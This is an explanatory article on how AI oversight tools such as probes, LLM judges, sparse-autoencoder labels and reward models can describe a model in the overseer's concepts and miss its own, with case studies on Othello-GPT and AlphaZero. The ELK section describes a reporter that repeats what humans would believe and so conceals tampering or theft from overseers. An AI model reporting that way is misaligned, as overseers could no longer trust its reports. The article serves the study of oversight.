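# When AI oversight tools describe a model in the overseer's concepts

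## How oversight tools get their concepts, and what counts as a mismatch

People who oversee an AI model check its behavior and, where they can, its internal computations, to correct it, restrict it or decide whether to release it. A large model produces more text than anyone can read, and its internal computations consist of numbers. Overseers therefore depend on tools that describe or score what the model produces and computes. A tool might label an answer honest, identify a part of the network that responds to legal language, or rate one reply above another. The concepts behind these descriptions and scores mostly come from the overseers. The model may group its inputs differently, and the tool will then give a clear, familiar description that does not fit the model.

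The *subject model* is the model that someone oversees or describes, here usually a large language model (LLM). The *overseer* is the person or model that chooses the tool, its labels or its rubric. An LLM splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token. Anthropic's plain-language article *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the whole process as turning words into long lists of numbers and then back into words.

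In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts. It need not have a natural human description. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) go further in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, arguing that existing human words are inadequate for understanding AI.

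### Four kinds of tool

An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades or labels another model's outputs by a rubric. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the judge as a function J(x, c) = y, where x is the item, c is the criterion and y is the verdict.

A *concept probe* is a small classifier that an overseer trains to detect a concept chosen in advance, using the subject model's activations instead of its outputs. The overseer collects texts with and without some property, records the model's activation h for each, and fits weights W and an offset b so that Wh + b is high for one group and low for the other.

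There are two kinds of automatic description of a model's internals. The more common kind begins with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network trained to approximate each activation h as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned set, h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where nearly all of the weights z are zero. Each direction is a *feature*, active on some inputs and not others. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual size of the set as 16,384 to 262,144 features, with typically under 1% of them active on any one input. That is too many to inspect by hand, so a language model called the *explainer* reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description. Given "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", it might write "mathematics". Another language model, the *scorer*, tests whether the description predicts when the feature is active.

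The other kind of tool, an *activation verbaliser*, doesn't use a dictionary of features. It is a language model that turns another model's activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) put an activation into a prompt in place of one token and have a copy of the subject model write a description. A second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

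A *reward model* scores responses. Developers train it on preference comparisons, in which someone picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that response A beats response B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the score as a proxy and warns against reading it as an absolute measurement.

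### Three ways in for a concept

With probes and judges, the overseer fixes the concept in advance. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *INTERPRETO*, a software library for explaining language models, distinguish concepts that someone specifies beforehand, as with probes, from concepts that an algorithm discovers in activations and a labeller names afterwards. A probe trained on "honest" and "dishonest" examples will place every later input somewhere between those two, whatever the subject model is doing. The overseer fixes a judge's concept less completely, because the judge model has to interpret the rubric. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) argues that when someone asks a model to score the quality of a response, the notion of "good" belongs to the model, but also partly to the people who trained and prompted it.

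Feature labels and activation text get their concepts from the describing model. An SAE learns its directions without labels, so the pattern comes from the subject's activations and the SAE's settings, and the explainer names it later. Explainers differ in their priors and linguistic habits, and Kim and colleagues note that they often write contradictory explanations for the same feature. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) discusses a subtler risk for a library of more than 33,000 concepts. The LLM that names the concepts may give a fluent name to a statistical pattern that matches nothing people would recognise, and an LLM judge shown the same evidence may find the name coherent.

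Text descriptions of activations also reflect the habits of the model that writes them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained their verbaliser on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, in short paragraphs with topic headings, and it kept that layout through all its later training. Although a layout is not a concept, its persistence shows that a describing model's initial tendencies can outlast training aimed at something else.

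Reward models learn their concept from human comparisons, and nobody writes the concept down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people make these comparisons under particular instructions, in a cultural context and short of time. Reasonable annotators disagree, and some reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) observes that the label records which answer in each pair won, but not the quality that decided it. If the more accurate answers in a dataset are nearly always longer, a reward model that scores length fits the data about as well as one that scores accuracy.

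### Merged, split, replaced, missing

A *mismatch* is a case where the subject model makes a distinction that the tool's description merges, splits, replaces or leaves out.

A description *merges* when it uses one word for two things that the model represents separately, as "sycophancy" does. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that models encode sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise along different directions, and that each can be strengthened or weakened without affecting the other. An overseer with a single sycophancy score could not tell which of the two had changed.

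A tool *splits* a concept when several of its descriptions divide what is one distinction for the model. *A is for Absorption* (2024) looked in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for features that track a word's first letter. For "L", a classifier did markedly better with two features than with one, so the SAE had divided "begins with L" between them. For "N", one feature did about as well as two. It is harder to tell whether the model itself has one distinction or two for "L". Splitting became more frequent at higher sparsity, a setting that researchers choose, which suggests that at least some of the splits come from the SAE.

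In the *replaced* form, the description names one thing, but the tool tracks something that usually accompanies it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) gives the example of a probe for "horse" in an image model. Most photographs of horses show pasture, so the probe may respond to pasture and miss a horse that is somewhere else.

A distinction is *missing* when nothing in the description corresponds to it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, trained a subject model on facts about invented people, confirmed that it had learned them, and then used two existing verbalisation methods to describe its activations. On the fully invented set, both methods scored zero on all six attributes tested. A missing concept can sometimes make the relations among the overseer's known concepts contradictory. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues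 (2026), in *Concept frustration*, detected such contradictions in language and vision tasks.

### What a study has to show

To show a mismatch, researchers need evidence that the subject model makes a distinction and evidence that the tool's description misses it. They often supply only the evidence about the tool.

Researchers can get evidence about a model by intervening on its activations. In amnesic probing, they take the direction w that a probe has found, subtract the part of the activation h that lies along it, leaving h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, and measure what the model then does worse. In activation patching, they copy the part along w from one input's activation into another's and check whether the output changes. Behaviour can also be conclusive, for instance when a model responds differently to two inputs that differ in a single respect.

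High probe accuracy shows that information is present in the activation, but Barez and colleagues stress that this information can be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later step. A null result from amnesic probing is only weak evidence that the model does not use the information, since the model may hold the same information in more than one place.

Testing the tool requires inputs that the subject's distinction and the tool's concept classify differently. Chen and colleagues set two conditions for judges. The verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the quality in question unchanged, and it must change when an edit alters that quality. A judge that always returns the same verdict meets the first condition perfectly but is useless. If a judge fails to react to a real change, that is good evidence that it misses a difference in the text. A mismatch also requires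 that the model that wrote the text draws that distinction, which the judge's failure does not establish.

Noise and plain error can look like a mismatch. A noisy judge gives different verdicts on the same item from one run to the next. A tool makes a plain error when it has the right concept but occasionally misapplies it, in no particular pattern. A mismatch produces systematic mistakes, which fall where the tool's concept differs from the overseer's. Averaging many runs distinguishes noise from the other two, because it reduces noise but doesn't remove a mismatch.

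Kim and colleagues make a similar separation in their categories for feature labels. Some features have descriptions that leave out a shared surface pattern, such as a common word ending, or a shared context, such as a topic or tone. Others are active on examples with no coherent pattern. Only the first kind can be mismatches, because in the second there is no distinction for the description to miss.

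### A probe that scores 95% and then 50%

Suppose an overseer trains a probe to detect harmful requests, but the probe detects only the subject model's distinction between requests with and without violent vocabulary. In 950 of 1,000 test requests, violent vocabulary and harm are either both present or both absent. The other 50 are either politely worded requests for something dangerous or harmless questions about how to kill a computer process. The probe misclassifies only those 50, so it scores 95% on the overseer's labels and appears to work well.

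The same probe then gets 500 of 1,000 new requests right, because vocabulary and harm agree on only half of them. That is no better than a coin flip, although neither the probe nor the subject model has changed.

The original test could not have caught this, as a short calculation shows. Let *a* be the share of inputs on which the two concepts agree, and let *q* be the share of the remaining inputs on which the probe matches the overseer's concept. If the probe is right wherever the concepts agree, its accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*)*q*. When *a* is 0.95, a probe that ignores harm entirely (*q* = 0) scores 95% and a perfect harm probe (*q* = 1) scores 100%, a difference of only five points. When *a* is 0.5, the difference is fifty points. A probe that does read harm but errs at random on one input in twenty scores 95% on both the original and the new requests. This distinguishes random error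 from a mismatch, which lowers accuracy more when the concepts agree on fewer inputs.

*Probing the Probes* applies the same idea to images, measuring "normal accuracy" on unaltered pictures and "hard accuracy" on pictures with randomised backgrounds. One family of probes had relatively low normal accuracy, but it held steady when the backgrounds changed and had the highest hard accuracy, so an overseer choosing by normal accuracy would have rejected it.

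The drop from 95% to 50% is still evidence only about the tool. The subject model may represent harm in another direction, which the probe didn't learn because vocabulary was enough to classify its training examples. To test whether the model itself uses the vocabulary direction, the overseer would have to remove that direction from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour, such as its refusals, changed.

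### How often, out of what?

How often mismatches occur depends on the unit being counted. Studies of feature labels count features, and Kim and colleagues sort 16,384 of them. Studies of judges count verdicts, often pairs of verdicts before and after an edit. Work on probes may count concepts, by reporting how many probes in a collection fail on hard inputs. An overseer probably cares most about the share of decisions, such as releases, refusals or training updates, that would have been different under a correct description.

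These counts can't be converted into one another. Suppose explainers mislabel 10% of the features in an SAE. Those errors affect almost no decisions if the features are rarely active, but they seriously undermine an audit if the auditor consults twenty features and half are mislabelled. Researchers also choose the number of features, since they can train a small or large dictionary on the same model. If a judge misses 60% of edits, averaging that with the 10% would be meaningless, because one is a share of edits and the other a share of features.

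Even for a single tool, the failure rate depends on the inputs. The probe for harm was wrong on 5% of one set and 50% of another. Chen and colleagues hold that a result for a judge is meaningless unless it is reported with the kinds of edit that produced it. Researchers who look for mismatches deliberately build inputs on which two concepts give different answers, so a high failure rate on those inputs shows that the mismatch exists. Finding out how often similar inputs occur in ordinary use requires a separate count on ordinary inputs.

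## Theoretical reasons to expect different concepts or shared ones

How often such inputs turn up depends partly on whether a model trained on human text and images ends up with roughly human concepts. Some theorists expect a model to form its own concepts, while others expect any good learner to arrive at much the same ones as people. Even if the model's concepts can be translated into human ones, an overseer still has to find the translation.

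### Two partly overlapping sets

Hewitt and colleagues picture machine concepts and human concepts as two partly overlapping sets, M and H. Their example of a concept in M alone comes from the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's 37th move surprised expert players, and the program went on to win. It may have recognised a pattern on the board that people had no concept for.

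No human word describes a concept that only the model has, but an overseer may at least notice that no label fits. Concepts that humans and models seem to share are more troublesome. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even these will turn out, on careful inspection, to differ. They cite the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity correlated reasonably well with sentiment on a standard test set. An overseer who sees the label "sentiment" may assume that the unit also handles sarcasm or mixed feelings as a reader would, which the correlation doesn't show. Hewitt and colleagues would write *sentiment* with a subscript M, as a reminder that this is a machine concept that partly overlaps with the human one.

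They also warn of confirmation bias. Researchers want to find human-like concepts in networks, and a familiar label makes them feel that their search is finished. They suggest that if anyone had really found a model's concept of safety, the safety teams at leading labs would use it instead of, or alongside, better human feedback data. This is weak evidence, since a lab could have found the concept and still prefer feedback because it is cheaper or easier to apply.

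The paper assumes that human and machine concepts differ, and supports this mostly in a reply to people who expect larger models to close the gap. It argues that a meaningless change to a prompt can drastically change a model's response, and that such cases will probably persist. It also argues that systems that surpass people will widen the gap, because people don't yet know how to do what those systems do. This second argument assumes that superhuman ability comes from new concepts, but such ability can also come from applying familiar operations faster and with fewer mistakes, as when a calculator beats people at arithmetic.

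### Natural abstractions

The best-known case for shared concepts is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth (2021) set out as mainly an empirical claim. It holds that a wide range of learners will find roughly the same small summaries of things, and that most human concepts are summaries of this kind. Small summaries can be enough because most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away from it. For example, a box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few quantities such as temperature are enough to predict its effect on the rest of the room.

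In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when a translation between two sets of concepts is guaranteed. They start from a problem, made famous by the philosopher Quine, that two models can make identical predictions while using completely different internal variables. Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, and each explains the connection between them with a hidden variable, Λ. For Alice to be sure that she could compute her Λ from Bob's, whatever his is, her variable has to meet two conditions.

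- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ carries no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H measures the remaining uncertainty.

Temperature meets both conditions for two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. A measurement in either region gives the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one region provide no further information about those in the other.

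The proof relies on Bob's variable also mediating between X₁ and X₂, which means that everything they share passes through it. Alice can recover her variable from either observation, so it is part of what they share, and Bob's variable therefore determines it. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, so Alice has no guarantee unless she can compute her variable from each of them. The result still holds when there are small errors in the conditions.

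The theorem gives only a limited guarantee about AI. Natural latents don't always exist. The theorem also requires both agents to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and a model that predicts better than its overseer breaks that assumption. Bob may also represent the temperature only implicitly, in the positions and speeds of all the molecules. A translation then exists, but it could be long and hard to find.

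Readers of Wentworth's post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that cultures and academic fields use different abstractions even though human brains are nearly identical. One reader found the hypothesis more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", because the concept of justice depends on human instincts and history as well as on the thing it describes. Wentworth granted that people near the equator may never form a concept of snow. But he held that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, so two minds that both have an intuitive concept of snow won't have slightly different ones. This contradicts Hewitt and colleagues, who expect slight differences wherever human and machine concepts overlap.

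Researchers also disagree about what convergence would show. *Abstractions are not Natural* attributes it almost entirely to similarities between the learners. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares it to the evolution of sharks and dolphins, which developed similar bodies under similar pressures. In this view, shared concepts are real but depend on architecture and training. Image classifiers illustrate this dependence on design. An ordinary classifier agrees with people about photographs of apples, but a faint pattern of noise can make it label an apple "toaster". When researchers trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once, the classifiers' concepts became more human-like, and the attacks that still worked made changes people could recognise, such as colouring an elephant green and adding spikes to turn it into a dinosaur.

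### Whether networks converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To compare two networks, they took a set of inputs and listed each input's *k* nearest neighbours in each network's activations. Their similarity score is the average fraction of neighbours the two lists share. If *k* is 10 and the lists share three neighbours on average, the score is 0.3.

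Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks resembled one another more closely. Using Wikipedia captions and the matching pictures, they also found that better language models aligned more closely with vision models. They propose that models converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and because larger models are more likely to contain the best one. They acknowledge that systems with different sensors may never fully converge, since touch, for example, conveys shape but not colour.

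The similarity measures themselves produced part of the measured convergence between networks. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffled the inputs of one network so that no real correspondence remained, then recomputed the scores to see what chance alone produces. For measures that compare each input's k nearest neighbours among n inputs, the chance score is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs. Measures that compare all the inputs at once have a much higher baseline, which grows with d, the number of values in each activation. Centred kernel alignment, for example, gives about d/(n + d) for unrelated random activations, which is one half when d and n are both 1,000. Reporting the best match over all pairs of layers inflates the scores of deeper networks further.

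After correction, the convergence in global measures largely disappeared. Agreement remained about which inputs are neighbours, but not about the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain such conflicting results by arranging the criteria for alignment in a lattice, a single ordered structure where different studies test different points. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that researchers have no consensus on what the representations converge to.

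An overseer needs much more than shared neighbourhoods. Two networks could both place a sarcastic compliment close to sincere compliments and insults, yet one could classify it as praise and the other as an insult. Most of this evidence also compares networks with each other rather than with people, and two networks could share a concept that people lack.

### Reading human concepts with a linear map

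Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't fully evaluate. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) base a proposal on the assumption that a simple calculation can recover each human concept from a model's activations. If this were true, an overseer would be in a stronger position.

A function λ represents a person's *ontology*, the concepts in which that person evaluates behaviour. For each course of action ξ, λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is present. The person's true evaluation is a weighted sum, G(ξ) = Σ λ_ω(ξ) · R_ω, where R_ω is the value the person places on feature ω. However, the person's feedback depends on the features they *believe* are present. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a video rewarded a robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. If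 the developers had known about this false belief, they could have attributed the reward to grasping rather than to the hand's actual position.

Nobody can write down a person's full list of features, so Lang and Forré propose using a capable model's activations, λ̂(ξ), instead. This requires a fixed matrix Ψ such that Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) exactly for every possible ξ, and they assume that one exists. In support, they cite many studies in which linear methods, including probes for truth and sparse autoencoders, recovered human concepts from activations. Those results make approximate linear translations plausible for many concepts on the inputs tested, but an exact translation on all inputs is a much stronger claim. The harm probe was also a linear reader, and it appeared to work when it scored 95% but later scored 50%.

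If the translation also carries over the person's beliefs, Lang and Forré prove that the model's features can express every evaluation the person might hold. Sufficiently varied feedback is then enough to recover the true evaluation. Without such a translation, the guarantee no longer holds. The model's features might still express some restricted sets of possible values, but if the person could value any combination of features, there will be some evaluations they can't express. Lang and Forré leave a theory of approximate translations to future work, so they give no bound on the damage from a small translation error.

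A linear translation can fail even when the model holds all the information. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a translator that decides whether a diamond is in a room by testing whether two of the model's variables are equal. If each variable is 0 or 1, the translator must give a high score to (0, 0) and (1, 1) and a low score to (0, 1) and (1, 0). No weighted sum can do this, because the scores of the first two cases always add up to the same total as the scores of the last two.

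Feedback can mislead even with a perfect translation. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates four blocks of code and overlooks a security vulnerability in one of them. The ratings are equally consistent with disliking vulnerabilities and with liking them, so a system trained on the ratings could learn to reward vulnerable code. Adding one block in which the person notices a vulnerability resolves the ambiguity, provided the developers also know what the person believed about each block.

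### A reporter that repeats the human's answer

In work published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano and colleagues study what a model learns from training on human labels. *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

In the scenario, an AI system operates a vault to protect a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and the system picks a plan whose forecast looks good to people. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to forecast the video correctly. The developers therefore attach a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on cases simple enough for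 people to label with confidence.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's variables for the diamond and converts them into human terms. A *human simulator* takes the forecast video and predicts what a person watching it would believe. When people are right about every training case, the two give identical answers. If a later plan involves a theft that people can't detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. Labelling errors favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them and so fits the labels better.

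*Ontology identification*, the part of this problem that concerns concepts, means finding how the variables in a model's representation of the world correspond to those in a person's. The correspondence may be simple. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, a reporter can search those points for the diamond and answer "inside the vault". The correspondence may also be obscure, as with a model that forecasts social change without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which people wouldn't recognise the model's variables as abstractions.

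ARC looked for training penalties that would favour the direct translator over the human simulator. Penalising complexity looks promising, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the translator grows more complex as the predictor does, and could become more complex than the simulator. In *ELK prize results*, ARC considered rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter could satisfy this by using the state as a random seed to pick among stories consistent with the video. These counterexamples come from deliberate searches for the worst case, so they show that a method can fail, but not which reporter ordinary training would produce.

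The predictor might have exactly the human concept of a diamond without the reporter using it. A concept probe trained on human labels is a small reporter and has the same weakness. This limits how much an overseer could gain from a model's concepts converging with human ones.

### Two dictionaries that both work

A translation that gives sensible results may still not be the right one. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) call a model interpretable to a person if running the model and translating its output always gives the same result as translating its inputs and letting the person reason from them.

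They illustrate the difficulty with a model whose concepts have Latin names. *Nulla* means none, *unum* means one and *par* means even. A translator swaps the two number words, mapping *nulla* to "one" and *unum* to "zero", but correctly maps *par* to "even". Given a certain picture, the model has *unum* on and *nulla* off, and outputs *par*. The translation reads "zero, not one, therefore even", which is correct arithmetic, so both routes agree despite the swap.

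A slightly different task shows why more data may not help. Suppose a model looks at two digits, each 0 or 1, and people check only whether it correctly classifies them as equal or unequal. The correct dictionary fits all four possible pairs, and so does the reversed one, because swapping every 0 and 1 leaves equal digits equal and unequal digits unequal. An overseer who tested every pair would still have no reason to prefer either dictionary.

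Barbiero and colleagues conclude that choosing between such translations requires more information. They suggest using a probe to match the model's concepts with known human ones. This is easy for digits, since anyone can label a picture of a zero, but people would mislabel an undetectable theft.

### Predictions an experiment could check

All of these views allow a model's concept to agree closely with the human concept of the same name on ordinary inputs. If Hewitt and colleagues are right, researchers who test the best-fitting labels on inputs designed to challenge them should find systematic differences nearly every time, and more of them in systems that surpass people. If Wentworth is right that natural abstractions are discrete, near misses should be rare, because a model would have either the same concept or a plainly different one. Agreement should also be closer for "tree" than for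 "justice". Wentworth planned to calculate the abstractions in simulated systems, train models on those systems and see which abstractions the models learned.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* implies that changing a model's architecture while keeping the data fixed can change how far the model agrees with people. It also implies that an input optimised to be as apple-like as possible for the model will reveal differences that photographs of apples do not show. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that models' representations will become more similar as the models improve. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends this prediction to people. If brains share the same representation, larger and more competent models should match brain activity more closely. Gröger and colleagues' version predicts only that agreement about which items are neighbours will remain after correction for chance.

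An exact linear translation should keep working on inputs where a concept no longer occurs together with the features that usually accompany it. If a non-linear probe did much better on those inputs, that would be evidence against an exact linear translation, though a powerful probe might be computing the concept from other information in the activations.

Testing a reporter requires cases where the experimenter knows the truth but human labellers make predictable mistakes. After training on easy cases, a direct translator would report the truth on these harder cases, while a human simulator would repeat the labellers' mistakes. The experimenter could also train several reporters from different random starting points. If they matched the training labels equally well but disagreed on new cases, the labels did not determine a single translation.

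## Game-playing models whose own concepts were recovered

For board games, a short program can replay the moves and give the exact state of the board, so researchers can label every position correctly and try other labels if the first set fits badly. Researchers studying Othello started with a human concept and later found the one the model used. In chess, they first looked for human concepts, then extracted some that seem to be absent from human games.

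### Othello-GPT and the colour of the discs

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc flips any unbroken line of enemy discs between it and another disc of the player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, with nothing about discs, colours or rules. After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with one particular opening move.

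To find out whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for probes on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, small two-layer networks, reduced the error to 1.7%. They concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

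The linear probes' error rate shows that they had learned very little about disc colour. Whether a square holds a disc is easy to read linearly, because a square stays full once someone has played there. About 47% of squares hold a disc, so a probe that detects every disc but guesses its colour will get about 24% of all squares wrong.

The researchers also tested whether the model used its representation of the board. They adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe's output showed a different colour for one square, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each legal move the model missed and each illegal move it predicted as an error. The model averaged 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59.

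### "Mine" and "yours"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe misclassified 0.4% of squares.

The game also works on a four-by-four board, which is small enough to show the difference. Call the columns a to d and the rows 1 to 4. White starts with discs on b2 and c3, and Black with discs on c2 and b3. Black plays a2, which flips the white disc on b2. White answers with a3, which flips the black disc on b3. Three of the squares then have these labels:

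| Square | Start, Black to move | After a2, White to move | After a3, Black to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| b2 | white, yours | black, yours | black, mine |
| c2 | black, mine | black, yours | black, mine |
| c3 | white, yours | white, mine | white, yours |

The discs on c2 and c3 keep their colours, but their relative labels swap after every move because the turn passes to the other player. The disc on b2 changes colour on the first move but is still labelled "yours".

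Suppose the model stores a number s for a square, +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and a number t for the turn, +1 for Black and −1 for White. The disc is black when s and t are equal. No weighted sum can test whether two variables are equal, so a linear colour probe fails for the same reason as the diamond translator. A probe trained only on Black's turns should do well on those turns, because "mine" then means black, but it would label every black disc white on White's turns.

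A nonlinear probe can combine s and t to convert the model's coding into colours. This is why Li and colleagues' probe worked, and why its high accuracy did not reveal that the labels were a poor fit.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which examines what probing scores mean, repeated the comparison on the released model. It also set a floor, the accuracy a probe could reach without working out any flips. The linear mine/yours probe covered 92% of the distance from that floor to a perfect score. The table gives the share of squares each kind of probe misclassified at the best or chosen layer.

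| Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | *How High Is 0.6?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 20.4% | 25.0% | 25.5% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 1.7% | 1.3% | 10.8% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | not tested | 0.4% | 1.4% |

The nonlinear colour probe did much worse in the newer test, perhaps because of differences in training. The linear mine/yours probe did well in both tests.

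### Evidence that the model uses the relative labels

Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the probe's "mine" direction to the model's activations at each layer. The model then averaged 0.10 errors in predicting the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the change. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the model averaged 0.02 errors. Together with the failure of the linear colour probe, these results meet both parts of the standard for a mismatch: the model makes the mine/yours distinction, and the colour probe misses it.

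We can't tell from the interventions alone which of the two codings the model uses, because editing through the nonlinear colour probe worked almost as well. Other evidence favours "mine" and "yours". Some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, draw only on the current player's moves or only on the opponent's. They switch between odd and even moves as the turn changes, which makes sense if the model is computing which discs belong to the current player.

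The model also has a direction for discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting it for one such disc changed the predicted moves in the expected way, with 0.49 errors against 1.69. In the relative coding, only flipped discs keep their labels when the turn passes, so this information would help the model update the board.

A linear code may not always reveal a model's own concept. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that calculates gravity, with a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. One researcher could call this a nonlinear code for distance, and another a linear code for squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. They use the Othello case to warn against "projecting our preconceptions", but add that the relative coding looks sensible in hindsight, because the rules are the same for both players. The concept that fitted was therefore also a human one,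 though not the one the first researchers had chosen. The correction was quick. Nanda reports in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the core results took about 20 hours of work, using the model that Li and colleagues had released.

### What later work added

Later studies confirmed that the board is encoded linearly and extended the finding to other models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that this encoding generally grows stronger with depth and that changing it at certain layers changes the predicted move. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear boards appear even in models with one layer and one attention head. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and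 found that they learned very similar board features. This gives some support to the idea that different learners converge, at least when they all learn the same small game.

The mine/yours description is still incomplete. In the second half of a game, the model often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has simpler methods for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves anyway. Yet editing the model's internal board late in the game still changed the predictions, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so the model was still using that board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) also points out that a separate probe for each square treats "mine on c2" and "mine on c3" as unrelated, although the square and the owner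 of its disc are distinct concepts.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Othello-GPT learned only to make legal moves, whereas DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who will win, and a search procedure uses it to explore continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in the network. They took some, such as king safety, from the conventional chess program Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained linear probes for each concept at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

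AlphaZero's designers built in what Othello-GPT had to learn, which is to represent the board relative to the player about to move. The network's input separates the current player's pieces from the opponent's, and the board always faces the current player, as McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) explain in their preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*.

The probes could predict many human concepts with high but imperfect accuracy. Many became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The network's implicit piece values also settled close to those that beginners learn. But the match with Stockfish's score for threats improved at first and then declined as AlphaZero grew stronger. Stockfish's score for material, the total value of the pieces, also became harder to read from the later layers after 100,000 steps.

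AlphaZero may have replaced these human concepts with its own, but the Othello case suggests that it may instead hold the same information in a form that a linear probe can't read. Among the largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's overall score were 12 positions that it rated much better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. McGrath and colleagues propose that AlphaZero's network looks ahead to the end of an exchange. Stockfish's scoring function doesn't need to, because Stockfish's search follows exchanges through. An overseer who labelled the probe's output "Stockfish's score" would miss that difference.

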